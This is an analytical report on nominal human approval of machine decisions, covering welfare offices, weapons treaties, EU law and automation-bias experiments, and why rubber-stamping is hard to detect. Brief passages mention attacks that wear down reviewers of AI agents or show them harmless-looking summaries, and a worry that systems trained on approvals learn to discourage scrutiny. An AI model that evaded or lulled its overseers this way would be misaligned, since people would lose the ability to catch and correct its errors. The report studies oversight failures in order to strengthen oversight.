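# Nominal human approval of machine decisions and why it is hard to detect

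## What a human-approval rule is for and how approval becomes nominal

A human-approval rule is a law, policy or company instruction under which a machine's recommendation takes effect only after an authorised person, the approver, agrees to it. Such rules cover welfare payments, police use of facial recognition, medical software, military strikes and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

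An approver who receives 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, with no time set aside for breaks or hard cases. If the machine is wrong in 1 case in 50, eight of those recommendations are bad, and the rule exists largely to catch them. An approver who approves everything without reading it lets all eight through and is still right 392 times out of 400.

That approver has given nominal approval, which means signing off without making a judgement that could have led to refusal. A real decision comes from someone who has the information, time, skill and authority to refuse, and who would refuse a bad case. Accuracy does not distinguish the two, because a careful approver can study a file and still get it wrong, and the careless one above is right 98 per cent of the time. They differ in what they would do with a bad case, and most files are not bad cases, so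 the difference usually does not show.

### What the rule is meant to secure

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) collects 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. Many treat human oversight as what makes a government's use of an algorithm permissible, but few explain what the human is supposed to achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists nine roles that lawmakers might intend the human to play, and three of these account for most approval rules.

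The plainest purpose of a human-approval rule is to catch errors. Some errors are simple mistakes of fact, while others appear only in context. For example, software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, and a physician who knows that the patient refuses them on religious grounds should set the estimate aside. Crootof and colleagues also cite Michigan's automated system for detecting benefit fraud, where an audit found that 93 per cent of the machine's unreviewed accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. An error rate of 44 per cent is still poor for a safeguard, and the gap is only a rough measure of what review added, because the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest.

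Approval rules also exist to keep someone answerable. Crootof and colleagues argue that it is fair to hold the approver responsible if the approver had the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Without those, the approver becomes what Elish and Hwang call a "liability sponge", a person who takes the blame for an outcome that he or she could not have changed. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control by giving people the responsibility to prevent harm but not the agency to do so. The record names an approver in either case, so from outside the rule can appear to keep someone answerable when it does not.

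The remaining purpose is to keep the power to stop or reverse the machine, as a pilot can take over from an autopilot. Gaube and colleagues point out that this requires the person both to understand that something has gone wrong and to have the means to act on it. A stop button gives the person a way to act but doesn't help them recognize the problem.

Some of the other roles on the list only require a human to be present. A human can be there to protect jobs, to slow the process down, or to serve as a "stand-in", a sign that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in these systems are stand-ins. An organisation that only wanted a stand-in loses nothing when approval becomes nominal, so it has little reason to notice.

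### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on oversight describe the human's position relative to a "loop" that runs from the machine's output to the act. Someone who must approve each act is in the loop. Someone who watches the machine and may intervene is on the loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues observe in *Humanwashing* (2026) that "on the loop" usually means a human could step in but does not have to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a position over the loop, for someone who sets objectives and reviews results in bulk, and ranks in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest arrangement.

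An action waits until an approver allows it, whereas under a supervisor it goes ahead unless the supervisor steps in. An approver who says yes to everything out of habit removes that difference in practice. The result is weaker than real supervision, because nobody is watching for exceptions.

Whether such a person still counts as being in the loop depends on the definition. Crootof and colleagues count anyone involved in a particular decision, effective or not, as well as the supervisor, because laws regularly put people in this position without making sure they can do the job. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, reserve the term for a person with some meaningful influence over individual cases. They separately ask whether a human appears to be in the loop. In nominal approval, a human appears to be in the loop but lacks that influence. They call this "skeuomorphic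 humanity", after design features such as the shutter click of a phone camera, which imitates a part the phone no longer has.

### Three routes to nominal approval

An organisation can keep the signature and drop the review on purpose. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, calls the result "quasi-automation", meaning a decision system that is fully automated except that a human rubber-stamps the output. The motive is often legal. Many rules on automated decisions apply only where no human took part, so adding a human, even one who does nothing, can exempt the system. Wilson and colleagues see this incentive in European data-protection law, which attaches certain rights to decisions based "solely on automated processing". A firm gains by saying only that it has a human in the loop, even though European regulators have said in guidance that token involvement does not count. Organisations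 may also drop the review to save time and money. A manager can bring this about without written instructions by letting approvers know that the queue must be empty by five o'clock.

**An impossible workload.** If a proper reading of one file in the 400-a-day example takes five minutes, the day's files need 33 hours and 20 minutes, and the approver can read only 96 of them in an eight-hour day. Either the other 304 are approved unread or all 400 get only a glance, even if nobody intends this. Wagner cites a figure from the European Union's border agency that guards have an average of 12 seconds to judge whether a traveller is legitimate, and thinks it unlikely that they would get much longer to assess an algorithm's output. Israeli officers told journalists that reviews in Gaza lasted about 20 seconds. The mismatch is worse with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell,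 Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents that generate plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than any user can meaningfully review them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action over a long task "impossible by construction".

Still, 72 seconds is enough to check that an account number matches a form, though not enough to decide whether a family should lose its benefits. The number of cases per day is therefore weak evidence of an impossible workload until someone has established how long a case takes. This route also overlaps with deliberate choice, because whoever set the quota at 400 may have known that it left reviewers too little time.

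**Gradual drift.** The approver starts out with enough time to check each case and intends to use it. At 72 seconds a case, 50 recommendations arrive each hour and on average one of them is wrong. If the errors fall at random, the chance that an hour contains none is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent. In those hours, an approver who checks every file finds no errors and could have skipped the checks without doing harm. Skipping a check almost never has a consequence that the approver can see. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the outcome "calibration debt": reliance on the machine grows with each satisfactory use, beyond what the machine's record warrants, and serious failures are too rare to reduce it.

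Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many similar requests, also tend to make approval nominal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, told a United States government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability of asking users to confirm each action. It also cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

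Drift can also leave the approver unable to return to careful review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because a person who mostly approves gets little practice in the work itself and loses the skill needed to recognize a bad recommendation. More speculatively, they worry that if developers train a system on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may come to produce smooth summaries that discourage scrutiny.

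### Why the record looks the same

Whichever route an organisation took, its log contains the same kind of entry: a case number, a recommendation, the name of an authorised person, a time and the word "approved". The rule requires approval by an authorised person, so engineers build the log to prove that this approval happened. The log does not show what that person would have done if the recommendation had been wrong.

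Kasneci and Kasneci conclude that a recorded human review may be little evidence that the organisation could have detected or stopped a harmful course of action. They also warn against reading too much into a high rate of agreement, since a run of unchanged approvals could come from either a very good machine or a ceremonial review. In the 400-a-day example, a perfect approver would approve 392 cases and reject eight, so a reader who knew the machine's error rate would be suspicious of 400 approvals out of 400. But an outside reader seldom knows the error rate, because finding the errors was the approver's job. If the machine were wrong once in 5,000 cases, a perfect approver would approve all 400 on most days.

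Brennan-Marquez and colleagues argue that when a system only appears to have a human in charge, citizens cannot properly debate whether they want that area of decision-making automated, because they cannot tell that it already is. Green's harsher objection is that oversight rules people cannot carry out give a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies shift the blame for a bad algorithm onto the junior staff who sign off on its decisions.

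### Rivals who cannot see each other's reviews

The problem is worse when several parties have promised each other to keep humans in charge. A party defects, or breaks the shared rule while others keep it, when its machines make the decisions and people only sign off on them. It can defect without intending to. If a military's reviews have become habit, the machine is deciding, as it would be if commanders had ordered the reviews to stop, though the military's leaders may sincerely believe they are keeping their promise.

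A side that defects gains speed. Assuming five minutes per review, a side that reviews properly needs five approvers to clear 400 recommendations in a day, while a side that has let review lapse needs only one, who could just as easily clear several thousand. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts military leaders will conclude that faster and possibly cheaper AI systems should replace human operators. But it also suggests that each nation has an interest in its adversaries keeping human control, because it would otherwise face weapons that pursue military objectives without human compassion.

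How bad this is depends on what the parties want. They may be in a trust dilemma, in which each would keep the rule if it were sure the others would, and break it otherwise. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which analyses a race between states to build superintelligent AI, explains that verification can then sustain an agreement without changing anyone's payoffs, because it provides the missing assurance. If a party would prefer to defect even when its rivals comply, someone must also be able to punish violations. Violations have to be detectable in both cases, but nothing comparable to satellite photographs of missile silos reveals whether an officer read a file before signing it. Each side may then break the rule merely because it suspects that the others will.

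This leads to a strong claim that neither inspection nor self-report reveals defection from such rules. An inspector finds a trained approver, a working "reject" button and a complete log. An organisation asked about its practice says that a person reviews every case, whether it is lying or believes this. The claim seems stronger for some routes to nominal approval than for others. A deliberate choice may leave a witness, and anyone can detect an impossible workload by comparing the number of cases with the staff rota, but drift may leave no evidence outside the approver's own habits. To refute the claim, a check would have to distinguish between two organisations with identical logs, only one of which would have stopped the eight bad cases.

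## What an approval must contain to count as a human decision

To tell a real decision from a nominal approval, an inspector needs a standard for what a real decision contains. Diplomats, defence officials, legislators and judges have each written one, and these standards differ in wording and legal force. The best-known phrase, "meaningful human control", comes from talks on autonomous weapons that have not yet produced a binding rule. European data-protection law is binding, and judges there have held that a decision can count as automated even if an employee took part in it.

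### Human control in the UN talks on weapons

"Meaningful human control" entered the debate through a 2013 policy paper on Britain's unmanned weapons. In the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025), the law lecturer Masoud Zamani points out that the paper used the phrase both for something a government should guarantee in each attack and for the line between permitted weapons and fully autonomous ones. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General listed what states took the phrase to include: enough information about the weapon and its surroundings, the ability to exercise judgement, and the power to limit targets, area and duration, to change the mission and to switch the weapon off. Zamani objects that this list mixes legal duties with technical features. He concludes that the phrase works better as a framework for reviewing weapons than as a test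 of a particular decision in battle.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. An expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) worked for three years from a running draft. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Such control "is needed" for the weapons to comply with international law, and states "should" secure it by several measures. A human in a responsible chain of command should assess the legal obligations, and commanders should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The weapon should be unable to change its own mission significantly without human intervention, and it should either disable itself or allow people to switch it off in time. In a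 separate paragraph, states are asked to reduce automation bias as far as possible.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) observed that the draft called for human judgement and control but did not make clear that weapons without them are prohibited.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after heavy revision on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats removed a provision for humans to review AI-identified military targets before an attack, as well as a requirement that the weapons operate predictably and reliably. The review provision was the closest thing in the text to a human-approval rule.

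The report still calls for human involvement, but its paragraph 36 now speaks of "control and human judgment". Days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a machine-made United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the older wording but accepted the new one, saying that the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, Türkiye's delegate gives a narrower reading, stating that the phrase sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records that Russia told a preparatory meeting the following week that states should choose the forms and methods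 of control for themselves. A government that holds this view can endorse the phrase and still decide that a two-second click satisfies it.

The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations on a binding text. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a negotiating mandate, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The expert group will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, hailed a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half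 full or half empty.

For nominal approval, the definition of the weapon matters as much as the clause on control. The December draft covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Read literally, that excludes a weapon if somebody has to press a button. An earlier version extended the definition to weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) welcomed that sentence as a guard against bad-faith readings, but it had been removed by December 2025.

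The group's chair partly closed the gap on the final day by recording that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing. A weapon that could fire unaided would then be covered even if its operators make it wait for a click. But targeting-support systems, software that finds, ranks or recommends military targets for people to approve, seem to fall outside the definition because they don't fire anything themselves. The question of nominal approval arises most often with these systems.

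### The American directive

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that "allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it.

Most of the difficulty in the rule comes from the words "appropriate" and "allow". "Appropriate" sets no minimum level of human judgement. This is deliberate, because the American position, as the Lieber Institute piece quotes it, is that no fixed level suits every context and that computers may perform some functions better than people. "Allow" makes the rule a requirement about design, so a weapon that gives its operator every opportunity to judge complies even if the operator never does so.

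In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) found a similar gap in the directive's original version. The directive separates semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones by whether a human operator selects the target, and it defined selection as the determination that a target is to be engaged. They asked what an operator must do to determine this, and whether saying "Go" is enough when the screen shows only one group of possible targets.

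President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. The Pentagon had not released the update by late September, and IANS describes the 2023 version's requirement for appropriate human judgement as the existing policy.

### Decisions about loans, jobs and benefits

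Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows exceptions, such as when the person has consented, but the person can then demand human intervention. A decision with enough human involvement is not "solely" automated, so it falls outside the article. European regulators state in their guidance that token involvement is not enough, that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and that the reviewer should consider all the relevant data.

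The EU's Court of Justice considered a case of late human involvement in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a SCHUFA score, and the agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant the loan. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency could say it made no decision and the lender could say it didn't calculate the score.

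The court looked at how far the outcome followed the score, so it did not need to find out what a loan officer was thinking. That is an advantage for anyone judging approvals, but it also makes the ruling a poor test of whether a review was real, because a perfect approver in the 400-a-day example would also follow the machine very closely. The SCHUFA reasoning protects the applicant whether or not the review was real, which may be what a privacy law should do, but it cannot distinguish a diligent loan officer with a good scoring system from one who never opens the file.

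Dutch courts have examined the human's role more directly. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems detected suspected fraud, and it told the court that employees had examined the cases first. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had failed to show that the human involvement amounted to much more than a purely symbolic act. This bears on the claim that nominal approval is undetectable, because the appeal judges expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done and did not themselves have to prove that the review was empty. In litigation against Ola, another ride-hailing company, Dutch judges found that software had docked drivers' pay without human involvement, so that case did not raise the question of nominal approval.

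Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets a minister specify by regulation which arrangements count as meaningful involvement. Those regulations could set a more precise test than any court has given, or a lenient one.

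Like the American directive, the EU's AI Act sets requirements for how systems are designed. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it in any given case, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The most concrete requirement applies to remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

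The Digital Omnibus amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until they apply, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main European rule for an approver in a benefits office. Article 14 will mostly ensure that approvers are able to refuse. A developer can comply by providing an excellent interface and a stop button, even if the approver then clicks "approve" 400 times without considering the cases.

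### The strictest standard

Gubrud and Altmann proposed a far more demanding rule in 2013. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from non-combatants, and to decide that the military aim outweighs the harm to civilians, "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". A commander who lacks that information must hold fire. The operator, who may also be the commander, must have firm control over which target the weapon engages, and must refuse to use a weapon that does not allow such control. Gubrud and Altmann paired the rule with a recording scheme meant to prove that a person gave the order.

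Almost nothing in a modern army would meet this standard if it were taken literally. A digital camera processes its raw data before anyone sees the picture. Radar software separates echoes from noise before it displays a dot, and a thermal image is computed from beginning to end. A soldier looking through binoculars meets the standard, as does a commander acting on a scout's word. Gubrud and Altmann allow an exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people react too slowly, but only under human supervision and never against human targets.

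A more generous reading serves the same purpose but can be met in practice. The machine may draw attention to something and turn signals into a picture, but it may not supply the conclusion that this is a lawful target. The approver has to reach that conclusion from material that no software has already interpreted, such as live video or an intercepted message in the original language. A commander could use a ranked list of targets to decide where to look first, but could not treat a place on the list or a confidence score as evidence. A machine's summary of the intercepts would not count as evidence either, because the software would have filtered them.

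Some approvals could still pass. An officer who watches a building for an hour after software has flagged it, and confirms from the video that soldiers are loading rockets, has made the judgement independently. A welfare officer could pass by opening the bank statements before looking at the risk score. Both checks are slow, which is a drawback of the rule. Gubrud and Altmann do not weigh another drawback, which is that a ban on relying on software would lead to deaths where the software recognises an ambulance more reliably than a tired officer does. The standard gives up some accuracy to guarantee that a human made the decision. For judging approvals, it is mainly useful as a sufficient test, because many approvals that fall short of it may also be human decisions.

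### Whether the judgement can come before the click

Every standard so far requires judgement near the moment of approval. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that human control is instead a series of judgements made over the life of a system. Engineers choose the training data and design the screen. Commanders decide whether to deploy the weapon, where, for how long and against what. Operators guide, watch and stop it, but on this view they have in some ways the least control of anyone involved. The article concedes that a badly designed interface can make an operator's intervention "more symbolic than substantive", and takes this as a reason to put the effort into the earlier stages.

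The operator is usually in the worst position to judge, being rushed, tired and dependent on what the software displays. If engineers have tested a weapon for two years, lawyers have reviewed it, and a commander has confined it for six hours to a stretch of desert containing only enemy tanks, an operator who then agrees to an engagement in two seconds has little left to decide. A longer pause might only add delay.

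The argument is stronger still where people have vetted the individual case. If analysts have spent three weeks establishing what a building is used for, the officer who approves the strike may need only 20 seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. In civilian offices, too, a manager may take half a minute to countersign a case that a caseworker has investigated, and nobody thinks the signature is meaningless for that reason. An inspector who timed only the final approval would reject all of these decisions, at least some of them wrongly.

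We can test this view by asking, for any given approval, who judged that particular case. For the building, the analysts did. They can be named, and they left notes and a record of their hours, so the inspector can examine their work instead of the officer's. In the desert, the commander judged that anything in the area matching a certain description was a fair target, but nobody judged whether the vehicle that appeared at three o'clock was a tank or a tractor. The commander's decision is sound as long as the desert contains what the commander believed it contained.

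The chair of the UN expert group made nearly the same distinction when recording how to read the definition of an autonomous weapon. According to the UN transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system counts as selecting the targets.

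The view is weakest when the software is statistical and there was no earlier vetting. In the 400-a-day example, the people who tested the machine and put it into service may have known its error rate and responsibly decided that eight bad recommendations a day were tolerable with a reviewer in place. But they judged the system as a whole. They did not know which eight recommendations would be bad and could not have looked at any of them. If the rule requires a person to approve each case, somebody thought that judging the system was not enough.

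Earlier judgement can therefore stand in for judgement at the moment of approval if it was about the same case and nothing the machine added afterwards changes the conclusion. Just Security recommends that states specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. An organisation that relies on earlier judgement should likewise be able to name the person who exercised it and produce the record. Without that requirement, no decision would count as automated, because people design, test and deploy every automated system.

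### Conditions that an inspector can check

The standards differ, but their requirements are much the same. *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a research paper for the German parliament, gives criteria for when a human's part in a decision to use force amounts to effective control: information and understanding of the system, foreseeability, monitoring, the ability to intervene effectively, and responsibility. Crootof and colleagues, writing about civilian systems, made the approver's responsibility depend on power, information, judgement and time. Information, time, skill and authority to refuse cover most of these criteria and leave evidence outside the approver's mind.

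| Standard | Information | Time | Skill | Authority to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN draft, December 2025 (GGE on LAWS) | Operators understand the weapon's capabilities and limits | Timely deactivation; nothing on length of review | Training | Ability to deactivate, or automatic self-deactivation |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Screens that trained operators can readily understand | Nothing | Training | Procedures for switching functions off |
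| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understanding of limits and correct reading of output | Nothing | Competence and training | Power to disregard, reverse or stop |
| EU guidance on GDPR Article 22 | All the relevant data | Nothing | Competence | Authority to change the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" | Left to "meaningful" |
| Gubrud and Altmann | Enough to decide without machine assessment | No figure, but too little information means holding fire | Not specified | A duty to hold fire |

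None of these texts states how long a review must take, understandably, since the right length depends on the case. But time is the condition that is easiest to measure and that organisations most often cut. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the American health insurer Cigna complain about the time spent on reviews. Instead of setting a fixed time, a law could require each organisation to measure how long a proper review takes and employ enough reviewers to allow that time.

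**Information** means what the approver could see before deciding. An inspector can look at the screen to check whether it shows the claimant's documents or only a name, a score and a button. It also matters whether the material could have revealed the error. If the machine misread a payslip and the screen shows only the misread figure, the approver can't detect the error, however carefully they look.

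**Skill** means understanding both the subject and the machine. A nurse who knows a great deal about wounds may not know which kinds of patients the software tends to fail on. Training records are easy to obtain, but they are better evidence of attendance than of ability. A short exercise on old cases would be a better test of ability.

Nearly every approver has **authority to refuse** on paper, so the inspector has to check how much more work it takes to refuse than to approve. Suppose that approving takes one click and refusing requires a ten-minute form. In the 400-a-day example, an approver who rejects all eight bad cases spends 80 minutes on forms. That leaves 400 minutes to read 400 files, or 60 seconds each instead of the 72 available to an approver who rejects nothing. If a supervisor also asks for an explanation of every refusal but no approvals, the authority to refuse is weaker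 than the job description suggests.

If the screen in the 400-a-day office shows the full file, the approver is an experienced caseworker, and refusing takes one click, the conditions of information, skill and authority are met. But if a proper review takes five minutes, the approver has time to read only 96 of the 400 files. If a colleague has already investigated every file and the approver only has to confirm that an account number matches, 72 seconds per file may well be enough, and the inspector should examine the colleague's work instead.

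### Would the approver have refused a bad case?

An approver can meet all four conditions and still click without thinking, so meeting them shows only that a real decision was possible. To establish that the approver made one, the inspector has to ask what the approver would have done if the same recommendation had arrived in the same circumstances but had been wrong.

This would-have-refused test resembles a proposal in the literature on weapons, quoted in the Lieber Institute piece, that the behaviour of the whole system, operators included, should "covary with moral reasons of a human agent". That is, if the reasons against an act change, the act should change too. If a school has recently moved into the target building and the strike would go ahead anyway, nobody was in control of the strike, no matter how many people approved it.

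The test does not penalise speed. An expert who can spot a bad file in ten seconds passes, and an inattentive reviewer fails even after spending five minutes on each file. Because no reviewer catches everything, the result for any single case is a probability. Over many cases it becomes a catch rate, the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that approvers reject. The test must count only errors that a competent person could have recognised from the available material, since it would be unfair to fail an approver for missing a forgery that would have fooled anyone.

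A real decision requires that the approver would let a good case through as well as refuse a bad one. An approver who rejects all 400 recommendations catches all eight errors without judging any of them. A plausible number of refusals doesn't prove that the approver is judging cases either. An approver who knows that auditors dislike a record with no refusals could reject eight files a day at random, the same number as a perfect reviewer. But each bad file would have only a 2 per cent chance of being rejected, so the approver would catch 0.16 errors a day on average, or about one a week.

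The test is hard to apply because most files give no reason for refusal. The eight bad files do test the approver, but the inspector can use them only after identifying them.

A caseworker who has time for 96 proper reviews a day might pick those files at random and approve the other 304 unread. Even flawless reviews would catch just under two of the eight errors on an average day, or 24 per cent. The caseworker would have made 96 real decisions and given 304 nominal approvals. Apart from the two or so refusals, every file would be logged as approved, and unless the system also recorded which files were opened, the log would not show which approvals were nominal.

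## Why approvers defer to the machine even when they mean to check

An approver may have the whole file, enough time and the intention to check it, and still let bad recommendations through. The usual explanation is automation bias, which leads to errors of commission and omission. A person makes an error of commission by following bad advice, as when a welfare officer approves a benefit cut based on a misread payslip. An error of omission occurs when a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the software leaves an underpaid family off its list and the officer never looks for families it missed.

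A human-approval rule only covers errors of commission, where the machine proposes something wrong. If the machine fails to flag an underpaid family, there is nothing to approve and the log has no entry for the case. The catch rate also leaves out these cases, so an office could score well on it even if nobody there had looked beyond the machine's list for years.

### Early experiments with simulated flight

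Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. *Automation*, Skitka's report on work with Kathleen Mosier for NASA in the late 1990s, describes an experiment in which 80 students monitored the gauges and map of a simulated aircraft. Half had only their instruments. The other half also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Skitka told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the instruments never did.

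Across 100 events, the aid gave no prompt at six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unprompted events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although a gauge or map on the same screen showed each one was wrong. Only one student followed none of them, and 23 per cent followed all six.

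The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses in 100 to about 89. A manager looking at the totals would reasonably keep it, and would not see that people had become worse at the events the aid got wrong. The students also underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time when the true figure was 94. An approver who voices doubts about the software may therefore follow it anyway.

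A second experiment, with 144 students, tested several remedies. Some students worked in pairs, and half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction. Neither measure made a detectable difference. Students who had ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions, and those told they must verify every instruction followed 3.31. Students who learned about automation bias beforehand followed 2.59, but they missed as many silent events as everyone else.

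Skitka then asked whether people had seen the contrary evidence and dismissed it, or had never looked. Seventy students read about an aircraft with an engine fire, where the computer indicated one engine and the gauges indicated the other. They also learned how reliable each source was. They generally chose the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably not checked their gauges before acting. This evidence is indirect, since reading about an engine fire is very different from flying, but it suggests that the failure occurs before people weigh the evidence.

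In a 2010 review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that neither training nor instructions can prevent it. That conclusion is a little stronger than Skitka's results support, since a warning about the bias cut errors of commission by about a third. Parasuraman and Manzey also attributed much of the problem to attention, which people withdraw from an automated task when other tasks compete for it. But *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites research that found automation bias even in people with only one task, and more of it where the machine's output was harder to verify.

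### How a check turns into agreement

In most approval systems, the recommendation is on the screen when the approver opens the case. It acts as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. An approver who has read "probable fraud" looks through the bank statements for signs of fraud, and an unexplained deposit that might otherwise have seemed like a gift from a relative now looks like income.

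*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured how strong the tendency to defer can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

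| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the best group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures do not carry over directly to a hospital, because the product was fictitious and made far more wrong suggestions than a usable product would. Its high error rate makes the deference more surprising in one respect, since the radiologists had many chances to notice that something was wrong.

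An approver who forms a view before seeing the machine's answer can still be misled by it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes research in which pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw an AI recommendation. When the recommendation matched a pathologist's own mistake, it reinforced the mistake, which the researchers called "false confirmation". Nobody changed an answer in these cases, so they would not appear in a record of changed answers.

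**A long run of correct outputs** makes approvers less attentive. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. The drop in attention can cancel the benefit of a better machine. Suppose the machine in the 400-a-day office makes eight errors a day and a wary approver catches six, so two get through. If the vendor halves the errors to four and the approver relaxes and catches only one, three get through.

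Rare errors are harder to recognise, even for someone who is paying attention. Suppose that 90 per cent of bad files look odd, and so do 10 per cent of good ones. If eight of 400 files are bad, about 46 will look odd, and seven of those will be bad. If the machine improves until it is wrong once in 5,000 cases, only about one odd-looking file in 550 will be bad. An approver who learns from experience will stop treating oddness as a warning, which is reasonable for most files but means that nobody investigates the bad one.

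Disagreeing takes more work than agreeing, even when refusing takes a single click, because the approver has to find out what is wrong and decide what the right answer would be. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a systematic review of clinical software that identified the effort of verification as one of the factors behind errors of commission, in which users follow incorrect advice. Explanations from the machine do not reliably help. They can make people rely on it more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easy compared with working it out from scratch. A two-page justification for a fraud finding may make the approver more inclined to accept the finding without making it easier to check.

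Skitka's students also made more errors of both types if they felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. Approving is formally an action, but someone clearing a queue can feel that it leaves things alone and that refusing is the action they would have to defend.

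People who supervise AI agents also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users have taken fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. An approver who relies on such signs can honestly report having checked, but a wrong answer can also be fluent and full of citations, so it would pass the same check as a correct one.

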